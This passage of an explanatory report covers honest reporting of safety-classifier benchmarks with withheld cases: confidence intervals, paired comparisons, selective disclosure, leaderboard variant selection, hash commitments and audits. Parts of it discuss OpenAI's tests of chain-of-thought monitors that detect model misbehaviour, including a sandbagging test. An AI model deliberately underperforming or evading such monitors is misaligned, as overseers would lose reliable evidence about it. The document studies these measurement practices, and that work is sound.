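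To bootstrap clustered cases, the publisher draws whole clusters instead of individual cases. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrases of test questions. A more cautious version, the hierarchical bootstrap, also resamples the cases within each chosen cluster. For F1, Anglin adds one pseudo-cluster containing a single case of each of the four kinds.

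Drawing whole clusters worked well with about three texts per person. With 30 texts from each of 20 people, coverage was 91.7% for this method, even with the pseudo-cluster, and 94.7% for the hierarchical version. Drawing whole clusters would therefore suit requests that each appear in three or four wordings, while the hierarchical version would suit a collection like METR's MALT, which averages 27 transcripts per task.

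Whether the interval needs adjusting for clusters also depends on what it describes. If a publisher draws single cases at random from the full set and the reader wants to know only about that set, the ordinary interval is usually adequate. Anglin found coverage of about 95% without adjustment when sampling texts directly from the whole population. But a reader who wants to know how the classifier would handle new requests needs the adjustment, even if the publisher has scored all 2,000 cases.

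### Comparing two classifiers on the same cases

Suppose that a second classifier catches 336 of the 400 positive cases, so its recall is 0.84 compared with the first one's 0.80. The test may still separate the two classifiers even though their Wilson intervals overlap (0.80 to 0.87 for the second, 0.76 to 0.84 for the first), because both were scored on the same cases. Any requests that are hard for both classifiers lower both scores, and that effect largely cancels out in the difference.

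A paired comparison uses only the cases on which the classifiers disagree. If b positive cases are caught by the first classifier alone and c by the second alone, the standard error of the difference in recall is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

where n is the number of positive cases. The same two recalls can come from very different patterns of agreement:

| Positive cases | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
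|---|---|---|
| Both classifiers catch | 312 | 272 |
| Only the first catches | 8 | 48 |
| Only the second catches | 24 | 64 |
| Neither catches | 56 | 16 |
| Difference in recall | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 95% interval for the difference | 0.013 to 0.067 | −0.012 to 0.092 |

The second classifier is clearly better at catching cases of this kind when there are few disagreements, but the difference could be due to chance when there are many. An analysis that ignored the pairing would give a range of −0.013 to 0.093 in both situations. Matching the paired result in the first column without pairing would take nearly four times as many cases.

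Readers who can see only part of a benchmark can't calculate the interval for the difference between two classifiers' recalls from the recalls alone, or even from each classifier's four confusion-matrix counts. The publisher has to supply either the interval or the number of disagreements between the classifiers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing the differences between models, their standard errors and the correlations between scores.

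Precision and F1 are harder to compare because each classifier flags a different set of cases. Lam and colleagues' method gives an interval for only a single F1 score, and they warn that an interval for the difference between two scores must account for both classifiers being tested on the same cases. The publisher can use the bootstrap, resampling cases with both classifiers' verdicts attached. Each resample gives an F1 score for each classifier, and the middle 95% of the differences between the two scores form the interval. If the cases come in clusters, the publisher should resample whole clusters.

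The more classifiers a table includes, the more likely it is that at least one interval misses its true value. Yuan and Jiang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Evaluation of Data Mining*, simulated a comparison of four classifiers on three measures. The 12 ordinary 95% intervals all contained their true values in only 74% of the simulations. Joint intervals, which are widened so that all of them contain their true values at the stated rate, raised this to 95% with a correction for small samples, but they were about 40% wider on average.

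*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and found that claims about their ranking held up only after accounting for both the pairing of results by question and the number of comparisons. A publisher that ranks several classifiers should also account for both, counting every classifier and threshold it tried, including those left out of the table.

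## Writing the report without selective disclosure

A report can mislead readers even if every figure in it is correct. On the invented benchmark, the classifier has an F1 of 0.727 on the full set, 0.842 on the 50/50 public sample and 0.848 in category A. Its mean F1 over harmful and harmless cases is 0.825. If the publisher printed one of the three higher numbers under the heading "F1", most readers would take it for the result on all 2,000 cases. This is *selective disclosure*, which means choosing which true results to publish in a way that makes the overall result look better or worse than it is. It can happen without intent to deceive, and readers of a truncated benchmark will find it hard to notice because they can't recompute the figures.

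### What to state, and the misreading it prevents

| The report should state | Otherwise a reader may |
|---|---|
| Which set each figure describes, and its size | Take a score on 100 public cases for a score on all 2,000 |
| TP, FN, FP and TN as well as the ratios | Be unable to check the ratios or calculate a measure the publisher left out |
| Prevalence | Expect the same precision where harmful cases are much rarer |
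| Whether F1 is pooled or an average | Overlook a category in which the classifier fails |
| The threshold, and the data used to choose it | Mistake a threshold fitted to the test for ordinary performance |
| Exclusions and missing verdicts, for each label | Assume that the classifier coped with cases it never judged |
| Versions of the cases, labels, classifier and judge, with the date of the run | Compare scores that come from different tests |
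| Every system, setting and category tested | Take the best of many results for a typical one |

Even careful authors can lose track of what a number covers. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily benchmark of everyday tasks. The paper gives the benchmark's size as 105 tests in the introduction and 102 in the methods section. The difference is small, but a reader can't tell which total an accuracy figure refers to.

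The name of the tested system can also be ambiguous. In its GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI explains that it generally treats the model's safety results as strong proxies for those of GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model run with more computation, and that it tests Pro separately in some areas. This shortcut is reasonable because OpenAI discloses it. Otherwise, a reader would assume that OpenAI had run every test on both.

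A publisher who tests a classifier through a company's servers should give the test date as well as the model's name, because providers change models after release. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues ran their tests every day from 17 to 31 August 2026, and the three best models often swapped ranks.

Cummins-Mburu and colleagues also object that developers write their own model cards and can leave out the benchmarks on which a model does badly. Their example is weaker than the general point. Google's Gemini paper reported 71.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but outside researchers got 65.22%. Different prompts or software could explain the gap, so it doesn't show that Google hid a lower score. If both sides had published their prompts, settings and model versions, readers could have looked for the cause.

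### A completed results table

For the invented benchmark, the main table could look like this. Category A has 1,500 of the cases and category B has 500.

| Set | Cases | Prevalence | TP | FN | FP | TN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 2,000 | 20% | 320 | 80 | 160 | 1,440 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.727 |
| Public sample | 100 | 50% | 40 | 10 | 5 | 45 | 0.889 | 0.800 | 0.842 |
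| Withheld set | 1,900 | 18.4% | 280 | 70 | 155 | 1,395 | 0.644 | 0.800 | 0.713 |
| Full set, category A | 1,500 | 24% | 312 | 48 | 64 | 1,076 | 0.830 | 0.867 | 0.848 |
| Full set, category B | 500 | 8% | 8 | 32 | 96 | 364 | 0.077 | 0.200 | 0.111 |

The notes under it supply what the table can't show:

> We ran version 1.2 of the classifier once, on 9 March 2026, at its default threshold of 0.5. We used version 1.0 of the cases and labels. Every case received a verdict, and we excluded none. People assigned the labels, and we used no judge model. F1 is pooled; macro F1 over the two categories is 0.479. For the full set, the 95% Wilson intervals are 0.623 to 0.707 for precision, 0.758 to 0.836 for recall and 0.693 to 0.759 for F1. These intervals do not account for wrong labels or for differences between these cases and real use. The public sample has equal numbers of positive and negative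 cases by design, so its precision and F1 are not estimates for the full set. We tested no other classifier, version or threshold. The classifier's developer did not fund the benchmark and saw none of the cases before the run. We withhold 1,900 cases because they contain working jailbreaks.

The first row is the result that the publisher claims for the benchmark. A reader who runs the classifier on the public cases can compare the result with the second row, and should get the same four counts. If the developer had used the public cases to train the classifier or set its threshold, only the third row would be free of that influence.

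Readers can subtract the public counts from the full-set counts to get the withheld counts, so leaving out the row for the withheld set would not hide them. They can also use this subtraction to catch mistakes in the table.

Many people will read only the headline, so it should include the most important qualifications, as in "pooled F1 of 0.727 on the full set of 2,000 cases, 20% of them harmful". This is still short enough for a headline, and it's much harder to misquote than "F1 of 0.727".

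### OpenAI's monitorability release

OpenAI has made public only part of its tests of whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. In the April 2026 release, Guan and colleagues clearly labelled the charts as results on the public part.

The captions also show that some of the released tests are incomplete. The released mathematics test includes only the full test's problems from AIME, an American school competition, and two other tests have similar limits. A test can therefore have the same name in the release and the full suite but contain different problems. Without the captions, someone who reran the open version could mistake the resulting difference in scores for an error in OpenAI's figures.

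OpenAI added full-suite results to the system cards of GPT-5.4 thinking, GPT-5.2 thinking, GPT-5 thinking and o3. The o3 card also has results for the older o1, but only on the tests that need no tools, so readers can compare o1 with the other models only on those tests.

#### A different metric

The release reports g-mean² rather than F1. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), a paper that uses the metric to follow models through training, defines it as

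g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of negative cases that the monitor correctly lets through, TN / (TN + FP). The invented classifier has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, so its g-mean² is 0.72. A monitor that flags everything has a specificity of zero, so its g-mean² is also zero.

Neither factor in g-mean² depends on how common positive cases are. The blog post *CoT monitorability* (2026) gives this as the reason to prefer g-mean² to F1, since a monitor's score shouldn't change just because the model misbehaves more often. When the invented classifier's prevalence fell from 50% to 2%, its F1 fell from 0.842 to 0.239, but its g-mean² would have stayed at 0.72.

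This makes g-mean² suitable for comparing models that misbehave at different rates. It is less useful to someone deciding whether to deploy the monitor, because at 2% prevalence about six in seven alarms would be false and the score wouldn't show it. That person needs precision at a realistic prevalence.

The exact name of a metric also matters. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) reuses six of OpenAI's tests but reports g-mean rather than g-mean² for some of them. The invented classifier has a g-mean² of 0.72 and a g-mean of √0.72, or 0.849. Someone who compared 0.849 in one paper with 0.72 in another would mistake the change of metric for an improvement.

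#### Minimum counts and a change of filter

Guan and colleagues left some points out of OpenAI's charts because they considered the scores too unreliable to report. They left out a score when a test had fewer than three positive instances. For tests that change the prompt, they required the change to have an observed positive effect on at least 10% of the problems.

A fixed minimum is better than deciding case by case, and if the report states it, readers know why a point is missing. But a minimum of three is very low. If a monitor catches three positives out of three, the Wilson interval for its recall is 0.44 to 1, so readers would still need the counts.

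The 10% rule applies to what OpenAI calls intervention tests. In these, the model answers each problem 30 times with a change, such as an added hint, and 30 times without it. The effect of the hint is the difference between how often the model gives the hinted answer with the hint and without it. If the hint has no effect, the monitor has nothing to detect, so the problem has to be left out.

In their original paper, Guan and colleagues kept every problem with an observed effect above zero. About half of the problems with no real effect will show a positive one by chance, so many of them passed the filter. On those problems, the monitor lost marks for failing to detect an influence that didn't exist.

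Requiring a larger effect removes many of these problems but creates another difficulty. A problem with a small true effect passes only if chance has made the effect look large. If the same answers then go into the score, the exaggeration goes in with them. Guan and colleagues avoid this by dividing the answers at random:

1. They use 60% of the answers, 18 with the hint and 18 without, to decide whether to keep the problem. The observed effect must be more than 1.96 times its standard error.
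2. They calculate the score from the other 40%, and still require a positive effect there.

The new filter changed a conclusion from a sandbagging test, in which monitorability had seemed to fall late in one training run. Fewer than 10% of the problems passed the filter from about step 600 onwards, so the late scores could no longer be reported. Guan and colleagues also read samples from before and after the drop and found that many of the late wrong answers weren't the ones the hint had suggested.

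The change deserves some suspicion because it followed an unfavourable result and removed that result. Still, OpenAI handled it well. Guan and colleagues plotted the old and new versions together, tested the filter on simulated data where the truth was known, and released the code. They also applied the new filter to the results in the system cards. Those results aren't directly comparable with the ones in the original paper, so anyone quoting a score should say which filter produced it.

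A hint may influence one model and not another, so after filtering, two models' scores on the same test can be based on different problems. The report should therefore include the number of problems that passed the filter beside each score.

### Reporting a private split

*GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out unusually detailed rules for reporting a private split. The benchmark tests whether models recognise private information in screenshots from AI agents that operate phones and computers. Of its 241 recorded tasks, 121 are public. The other 120 are private because some of them contain real personal information.

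Outside developers can have a model tested on the private tasks, under these rules:

- The public and private scores must appear separately.
- The private results consist only of aggregate figures, with no screenshots, labels or verdicts on single cases.
- The data, prompts, judge model, settings and scoring code stay fixed, and each result is tied to their versions.
- A record of each run includes the model's name and version, the time, the number of retries and the reasons for any failures.
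- If someone withdraws consent, their data leaves the benchmark, and a changelog documents the change.

Many reports leave out the number of retries, which is useful to know. A publisher who repeats each failed request until the classifier returns a verdict may get one on every case, while a deployed system that sends each request only once would not.

When a benchmark publishes all four counts, its changelog can reveal information about removed cases. If the maintainers remove one person's only screenshot and the number of true positives falls from 320 to 319, readers can tell that the screenshot contained private information and that the model found it. Removing cases in batches would avoid this.

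Wang and colleagues don't entirely follow their own rule on separation. Their main experiments use the public and private tasks together, so an outsider with the public half can't reproduce the exact figures. They claim only that the public half is enough to reproduce the main trends. They also report 135 tasks recorded on Android phones, but the numbers for the two phone models, 104 and 32, add up to 136. Publishing counts helps to expose small errors like this.

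Wang and colleagues openly explain why the benchmark reports recall but not standard precision. Annotators didn't mark every minor piece of private information, so a model that correctly flagged an unmarked piece would be given a false positive. Instead, Wang and colleagues count an error when a model flags a region that annotators explicitly marked as harmless. This is sensible, and because they explain it, readers know that the benchmark has no ordinary F1.

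Their results also show how much depends on the choice of measure:

| Average over eight models | Android | PC |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly decides whether a screenshot contains private information | 89.0% | 63.3% |
| Finds each private item | 52.9% | 13.5% |
| Finds the item and labels it correctly in every respect | 8.8% | 0.6% |

A company could advertise 89% and a critic could quote 0.6%, both truthfully. Wang and colleagues report all six figures.

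### Choosing the best of several results

Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a classifier on the invented benchmark and publishes the best score. All ten versions would average an F1 of 0.727 over many sets of 2,000 cases, but on any one set their scores vary by chance, with a standard error of about 0.017. If these variations are independent, the highest of the ten scores will be about 0.026 above the average, or 0.753.

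The published score is correct for those 2,000 cases, but on new ones the winner would be expected to fall back to 0.727. Variants of one classifier tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the gain:

| Variants tested | Independent scores | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.026 | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| 27 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.011 |

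#### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) brought this problem to wide attention in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, on which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Some companies could test several private variants of a model and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 variants before it launched Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge in the paper.

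The paper simulates the effect by drawing variants from a family with an average score of 1,200 and recording the highest. The size of the gain is unclear, because the paper gives about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. The two figures can't both be right for the same simulation, since testing more variants can only raise the expected maximum.

In an experiment on the live leaderboard, two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

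LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the researchers chose the spread of scores in the simulation, and that the spread determines the gain. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also notes that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, and it rejects the charge of favouritism, saying that any provider may submit private variants if there is capacity.

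LMArena is right about the simulation, which shows the direction of the effect but not its size. It is also right that the two copies don't differ significantly, since the 17-point gap is only slightly larger than its standard error. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that chooses between two results gets the higher one even when they differ only by chance. The gap in the second experiment is harder to interpret because those versions may differ in quality.

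LMArena's best argument is that new votes keep arriving after a model's release, so the advantage from selection fades. The company promised that if more than ten models had been in private testing at once, it would mark a score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. The publisher of a fixed benchmark can't use this defence, because running the winning classifier again on the same 2,000 cases would reproduce most of its lucky score.

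A publisher can instead choose the variant using one half of the cases and report its score on the other half, as OpenAI did for its filter. Halving the cases from 2,000 to 1,000 widens the margin of error for F1 from about ±0.033 to about ±0.047. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every variant's score and limiting how many variants a company may test at once, for example to three. Publishing every score takes little work for a benchmark with one table, and it shows readers how much choice the publisher had.

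#### How many hidden variants a margin can survive

Readers usually don't know how many variants a developer tested. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore ask how many hidden variants would be enough to make a published lead unconvincing.

In the previous section, the second classifier's recall was 0.04 higher than the first's. In the version with few disagreements, that lead is 2.86 standard errors. If the two classifiers were equally good, the probability that the second would lead by at least that much is about 0.0021. With k hidden variants, the probability that at least one would do so well is at most k times that, which stays below 5% up to k = 23. The lead is therefore good evidence if the developer tried 20 variants, but it no longer meets the 5% standard if they tried 30.

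This correction, known as Bonferroni's, is valid whatever the correlation between the variants, but it can be too strict when they are similar. Yang and Chen calculate a more exact limit for each assumed correlation and plot the results as a curve. In their illustrations, 27 related variants require the same correction as between 5 and 19 independent ones. The curve doesn't estimate how many variants a company tested, and the correlation among private models remains an assumption.

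The choice of score affects that correlation. In one family of models, the correlation was 0.90 for results on individual questions but only 0.46 for overall scores. The overall score gave two benchmarks equal weight, and the smaller one, with under 9% of the questions, produced 91% of the random variation. Macro F1 has the same weakness, because a small category's F1 is much noisier than a large one's. A developer who picks the variant with the best macro F1 may be choosing mostly on luck in the smallest category.

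Yang and Chen then examined 394 pairs of neighbours on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. In 391 of them, the higher model's lead wasn't statistically significant, even without any allowance for hidden variants. The typical lead was only 0.17 standard errors. Moving up one place therefore usually doesn't show that a model is better, although models far apart in the ranking may still differ clearly. For most claims that a model beats its neighbour, hidden selection is a secondary problem, because an ordinary margin of error is enough to show that the claim is unsupported.

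### Who paid and who had access

Selective disclosure can also mean leaving out the circumstances of a test, such as who funded the benchmark. FrontierMath is a set of difficult, mostly private mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them. Epoch disclosed only around that time that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems were surprised to learn it.

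In January 2025, Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, though not to a separate holdout set. Epoch also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier.

The problems were hidden from the public and from other developers but largely open to OpenAI, whose result made the news, so they were not "private" in the sense many readers assumed. None of this shows that OpenAI trained on them. A report on a truncated benchmark should state who paid for the benchmark, who owns the cases, and which developers have seen cases or labels, with dates. If a tested system's developer has had access to part of the withheld set, the report should give results on the remaining part in a separate row.

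### What current guidance asks for

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that test AI, issued *Best Practice* for outside evaluators. *Best Practice* covers several items in the table of misreadings above. It recommends numbering the versions of each evaluation, reporting margins of error on results, checking any judge model against human judgements on a representative sample, and keeping full logs with the model version, provider and settings.

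The advice on settings is the most useful for preventing selective disclosure. Evaluators should record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones. They should tune prompts and settings on different cases from those used for the final result. As a starting point, the Network suggests using a handful of cases for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test.

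Those shares would leave only 400 to 600 of the invented benchmark's cases for the published result, including 80 to 120 positive ones if the split kept the same prevalence. The margin on recall would be about ±0.07 to ±0.09, compared with ±0.04 for the full set. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. A publisher who only needs to choose a threshold can probably do so with a few hundred separate cases.

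The document also describes preregistration as best practice, meaning that researchers agree on their approach before collecting data. In AI testing, this includes drafting the results report before the run. A publisher of a classifier benchmark can do this easily by drawing up the results table with its cells empty. The publisher then needs to explain any row it later removes.

The guidance deals mainly with existing capability tests and doesn't cover how to build an evaluation, test safeguards or interpret results. Publishers therefore have to look elsewhere for rules on reporting a public sample alongside a withheld set, and GUIGuard-Bench is a better model for this.

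The Network builds on AI 800-2, NIST's guidance on automated benchmark evaluations. It takes three test-design principles from NIST: results should be comparable, conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. The first two can conflict in a report on classifiers, because a common threshold makes the systems easy to compare but customers may use different thresholds. Publishing results at both the common threshold and each classifier's default would serve both purposes, provided the publisher chose the two in advance.

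STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard, is narrower because it began with chemical and biological tests. It goes further on interpretation, since it asks developers to explain in their model reports how a test relates to a threat and what the result implies about the risk. For the invented benchmark, the report would explain that a recall of 0.800 means the classifier misses one harmful case in five, so users probably shouldn't rely on it as their only safeguard.

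### Legitimate limits and flattering ones

Privacy, danger and small numbers can be good reasons to leave a figure out, but they can also be excuses. The reason is easier to believe if the publisher set the rule for omitting figures before seeing any results, applied it to every system, and published a coarser figure in place of the missing one.

In the invented benchmark, uncertainty is not a good reason to leave out category B's F1 of 0.111. Even the upper end of its 95% interval, 0.20, is far below the overall F1 of 0.727, so the classifier does very badly there despite the uncertainty. Omitting the row would make the classifier look better than it is. The publisher can also calculate the margin of error that MLCommons requires for category results.

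If category B had contained two positive cases instead of 40, the argument for omitting its F1 and printing only the counts would be stronger. If even the counts could identify someone or help an attacker, the publisher could merge the category with another and state which two were merged.

A publisher that sells its own guardrail may have the opposite incentive, to leave out the categories in which a competitor does well. Every remaining figure would still be true. Rules for omission should therefore apply equally to good and bad results, and the report should disclose whether the publisher has a product in the table.

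If a result is missing from a table, its cell should give the reason, such as "not run", "fewer than 10 positive cases" or "withheld because it could guide an attack". A dash could mean any of these. With the reason stated, a reader can at least count the missing results for each system and see whether they fall mainly on one side of the comparison.

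## Letting outsiders check figures they cannot recompute

Even with a complete and honest report, readers of the invented benchmark have to take most of its results on trust, because they can't run the classifier on the 1,900 withheld cases. But outsiders can still check parts of the result. The stronger checks generally cost more or require showing someone the cases:

| Means of checking | What outsiders can confirm | What they still take on trust | Main cost |
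|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring script and outcome of each case | The arithmetic | Every label and verdict | An hour or so of work |
| Commitment | The withheld set hasn't changed | The labels, the choice of cases and the run | Seconds of computing |
| Random audit | Few records are wrong | The auditor's judgement | Expert time; the auditor sees some cases |
| Independent rerun | The classifier produces the reported counts | The evaluator and the labels | The evaluator needs every case and the classifier |
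| Sealed hardware | A known program scored the committed cases | The hardware's maker and the labels | Special machines |
| Cryptographic proof | A known program scored the committed cases | The labels and the choice of cases | Hours to days of computing for a large model |

### Outcomes without content

The publisher can start by releasing the scoring script with a file of 2,000 rows, one per case. Each row has a random case number, the category, the label and the classifier's verdict, but no text. Anyone can run the script to get the four counts and calculate figures the report left out, such as macro F1.

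*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) releases all 7,909 decisions behind its results. It tests whether AI agents treat people differently in hiring, lending and medical triage when only the name changes. Stored decisions are especially useful when a method turns out to be wrong, because any reader can apply the corrected method without paying for model calls. An early draft of the paper divided the spread of scores across six groups by the difference between two runs, and mistakenly took the result, about 2.4, as a sign of substantial disparity. Six scores naturally spread wider than two, so the ratio would be about 2.25 even with no disparity.

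Readers can't tell from an outcome file whether the publisher invented the rows. A file that is too detailed can also reveal labels. A developer who kept the prompts from the test could match them to the rows by the classifier's exact scores, so the file should record the classifier's output only as "flagged" or "not flagged". If several classifiers share one set of case numbers, the pattern of their verdicts could identify cases in the same way. Numbering the cases separately for each classifier prevents this, but readers then need the publisher to supply the number of disagreements for paired comparisons.

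### How a commitment works

A *commitment* is a published fingerprint that fixes the content of the withheld set without revealing it. The publisher creates it in five steps:

1. Write each withheld case and its label as a record in a fixed format.
2. Generate a *salt* for each record, which is a string of random bytes (32 is plenty), and keep it secret.
3. Put the salt, case and label together through SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a 256-bit number called a hash. Changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to make two records with the same one.
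4. Hash the record hashes in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and continue until one hash remains. This is the *root*.
5. Publish the root, the number of records and the date somewhere the publisher can't edit later.

This structure is a hash tree, or Merkle tree. With four records, the publisher hashes h₁ with h₂ and h₃ with h₄, then hashes the two results to get the root. To open the third record, the publisher reveals its case, label and salt, along with h₄ and the combined hash of h₁ and h₂. A checker can then recompute the root and compare it with the published one. Opening one of 1,900 records takes 11 extra hashes, or 352 bytes, and reveals nothing about the other cases.

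The tree saves space, but a small benchmark does not need it. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes NoCherry, a system that publishes the whole list of salted hashes. At about 67 bytes per item, the list for the invented benchmark would be about 127 kilobytes.

### Why every record needs its own salt

Without salts, anyone can test a guess by hashing it and looking for a match. If an attacker suspects the prompts follow 50 templates with 10,000 possible substances filled in, there are 500,000 candidates. Karamuk and colleagues' laptop committed to 100,000 items in 200 milliseconds, so checking all the candidates would take about a second. If the publisher drew the cases from a public collection of conversations, the attacker could hash the whole collection.

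Labels are even easier to guess, because there are only two. A developer who kept the prompts from a test could hash each one with "harmful" and with "harmless" and learn the label of every case. The salt prevents this by adding 256 random bits to each record, too many for anyone to guess. Each record needs its own salt, because opening one case would otherwise reveal the salt for all the others.

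### What a commitment leaves unproven

A commitment can't show that the labels are correct, because a wrong label produces just as valid a hash as a right one. It also can't show that the publisher chose the cases fairly. A publisher could collect 3,000 cases, drop 1,000 that a favoured classifier got wrong, and commit to the rest. Checking the committed items can't reveal what the publisher left out, a limit that Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge.

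A commitment also does not show that the reported run used the committed set. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) point out in *TRUCE* that an owner could show the auditor a good dataset and test models on a poor one.

### AgentFairBench's private split

AgentFairBench has 48 public profiles of applicants and patients and 36 private ones. Morla and colleagues published a manifest for the private split that gives its size, the mix of domains and difficulty levels, the rules for writing the profiles, a shortened SHA-256 hash of each profile and a hash of the whole file. They say that this lets a third party confirm, without seeing a profile, that the split existed before anyone was scored on it, that it has the stated composition, and that nobody has swapped it since.

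The hashes alone can't support all of this. The hash of a lending profile looks like the hash of a hiring profile, so an outsider can't confirm the composition until someone opens the file. To rule out a swap, someone with access to the profiles also has to hash them again and compare the results with the manifest. The manifest is useful because the maintainers can show the file to an auditor in confidence, and the auditor can check whether it is the one they committed to. The starting date is only as reliable as the record of when the manifest appeared.

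The hashes of the public profiles cover only the text and have 16 hexadecimal digits, or 64 bits. If the private hashes work the same way, an outsider couldn't guess a whole profile, because each has 40 to 75 words written for the benchmark. But a dishonest maintainer who planned ahead could produce two versions of a profile with the same short hash in about five billion attempts, which would take a computer a few hours. A full-length hash of the whole file would prevent this.

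Morla and colleagues acknowledge that the manifest doesn't show whether the profiles are well made, so they asked one practitioner in each field to review the public ones. The reviewers agreed with 40 of the 48 difficulty labels overall, but with only 67% in triage, partly because triage ranks patients by urgency and doesn't turn anyone away, so "clear no" made little sense as a label. The private profiles follow the same specification and could well have the same problem.

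The leaderboard separates results by how well the maintainers have checked them:

| Level | What the maintainers do | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Run the model on the private profiles | How the model does on profiles that were not published |
| Trace-only | Recalculate the score from the submitted decisions and look for signs of a leak | The arithmetic is right |
| Self-reported | Neither of these | The submitter says that it followed the protocol |

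Every result in the paper is self-reported, including those from the maintainers' own runs, and to their credit the maintainers label them this way. Even a verified result would protect readers only from a dishonest submitter, because the maintainers own the private profiles and run the test. An outside party would have to check the maintainers' own work.

### Auditing a random sample

Suppose that after the run, the publisher of the invented benchmark commits to a record for each withheld case, containing the case, its label and the classifier's verdict. An auditor picks some records at random, checks each against the commitment, and judges its label by the published rubric. The auditor then reruns the classifier to see whether it gives the same verdicts, which also tests whether the reported run used these cases.

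If a share w of the records is wrong, the probability that n random draws miss all of them is (1 − w)ⁿ. With 5% wrong and 59 draws this is 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048, so the auditor finds at least one wrong record with a probability of just over 95%. Rarer errors take more draws:

| Share of records that are wrong | Draws for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

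The number of draws an auditor needs barely depends on the size of the benchmark, unless the auditor draws a large part of it. Rajore and colleagues use 100 draws in their example. A dataset with 5% bad items would have a 0.006 probability of passing that audit.

An audit of 59 records can find no errors and still overlook some that matter for F1. Suppose that 40 of the withheld true negatives are mislabeled harmful cases. Correcting their labels would make them false negatives, lowering recall from 0.800 to 0.727 and F1 from 0.727 to 0.696. The 59 draws would include none of the 40 about 28% of the time. Correcting even 13 such errors would lower F1 by 0.01, and an auditor would need about 390 draws for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

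An auditor who tolerates no errors will fail many honest publishers. If 2% of the labels are ordinary annotation mistakes, 59 draws will include at least one of them 70% of the time. The audit should fail at once if a record doesn't match the commitment or the publisher refuses to open it. Disputed labels should instead count towards an estimated error rate, with a limit that both sides agree on beforehand.

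The auditor must choose the cases after the publisher has committed, because a publisher who knows the 59 case numbers in advance can correct only those records and leave the errors in the other 1,841.

### When the owner picks the auditor

One objection to audits is that they replace one trusted party with another. The owner usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again. In Rajore and colleagues' method, the auditor also picks the cases, and nobody else can check whether the choice was random.

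NoCherry takes that choice away from both of them. The publisher signs the list of salted hashes and sends it to several independent servers, which record the time. A number from a randomness beacon, a network that publishes a new unpredictable number every three seconds, then determines the sample. That number is generated after the servers receive the list, and anyone can repeat the selection afterwards. Outsiders only have to trust that not enough of the beacon's operators collude to control it and that at least one of the required servers is honest.

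A publisher could still commit to the same data many times with new salts and show only the luckiest draw. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that with 10 bad items among 1,000 and a 10% sample, a cheating publisher has a 0.35 probability of passing a single audit, and 0.88 if it can make five hidden attempts. To prevent this, the people relying on the audit choose a name for the audit in advance, and each server accepts only one commitment under that name. After the draw, they ask the servers directly what the publisher registered, so the publisher can't hide a bad draw. However, a server failure may make an honest audit fail.

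The evidence for NoCherry is still limited. In 630 trials with a live beacon, no two servers that accepted a commitment disagreed about which number to use, but all three servers ran on a local test system. Karamuk and colleagues haven't yet reported results from its use in a real benchmark.

Public randomness lets readers trust how the cases were drawn, but they still depend on the auditor to decide whether each prompt is harmful and to keep the opened cases secret. A publisher can reduce this dependence by letting a funder or regulator appoint the auditor, or by giving the same cases to two auditors who work separately and publishing how often they agree. If the audited cases aren't dangerous, the publisher can also release them afterwards so that everyone can judge the labels.

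### Reruns by an independent evaluator

An independent evaluator who has the withheld cases and the classifier can repeat the whole test. A well-known, long-running example outside language models is NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test. As Truong and colleagues describe it, NIST tests every vendor on the same private images in the same environment. It already did so in the 2006 edition, and it often keeps the images secret even after a test ends. NIST publishes detailed reports and leaderboards that governments and the biometrics industry rely on.

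NIST's results are no easier to recompute than a private company's, but people trust them mainly because NIST is a neutral public body with no face recognition product to sell. Truong and colleagues rate this trust as high but the openness of the test's design as only moderate, because outsiders can see little of the specific tasks. A guardrail company can't earn the same trust for its benchmark just by keeping the cases secret. It would have to give them to a body like NIST, or at least to reviewers it doesn't control. This would be a wider form of the access that MLCommons plans for authorised reviewers.

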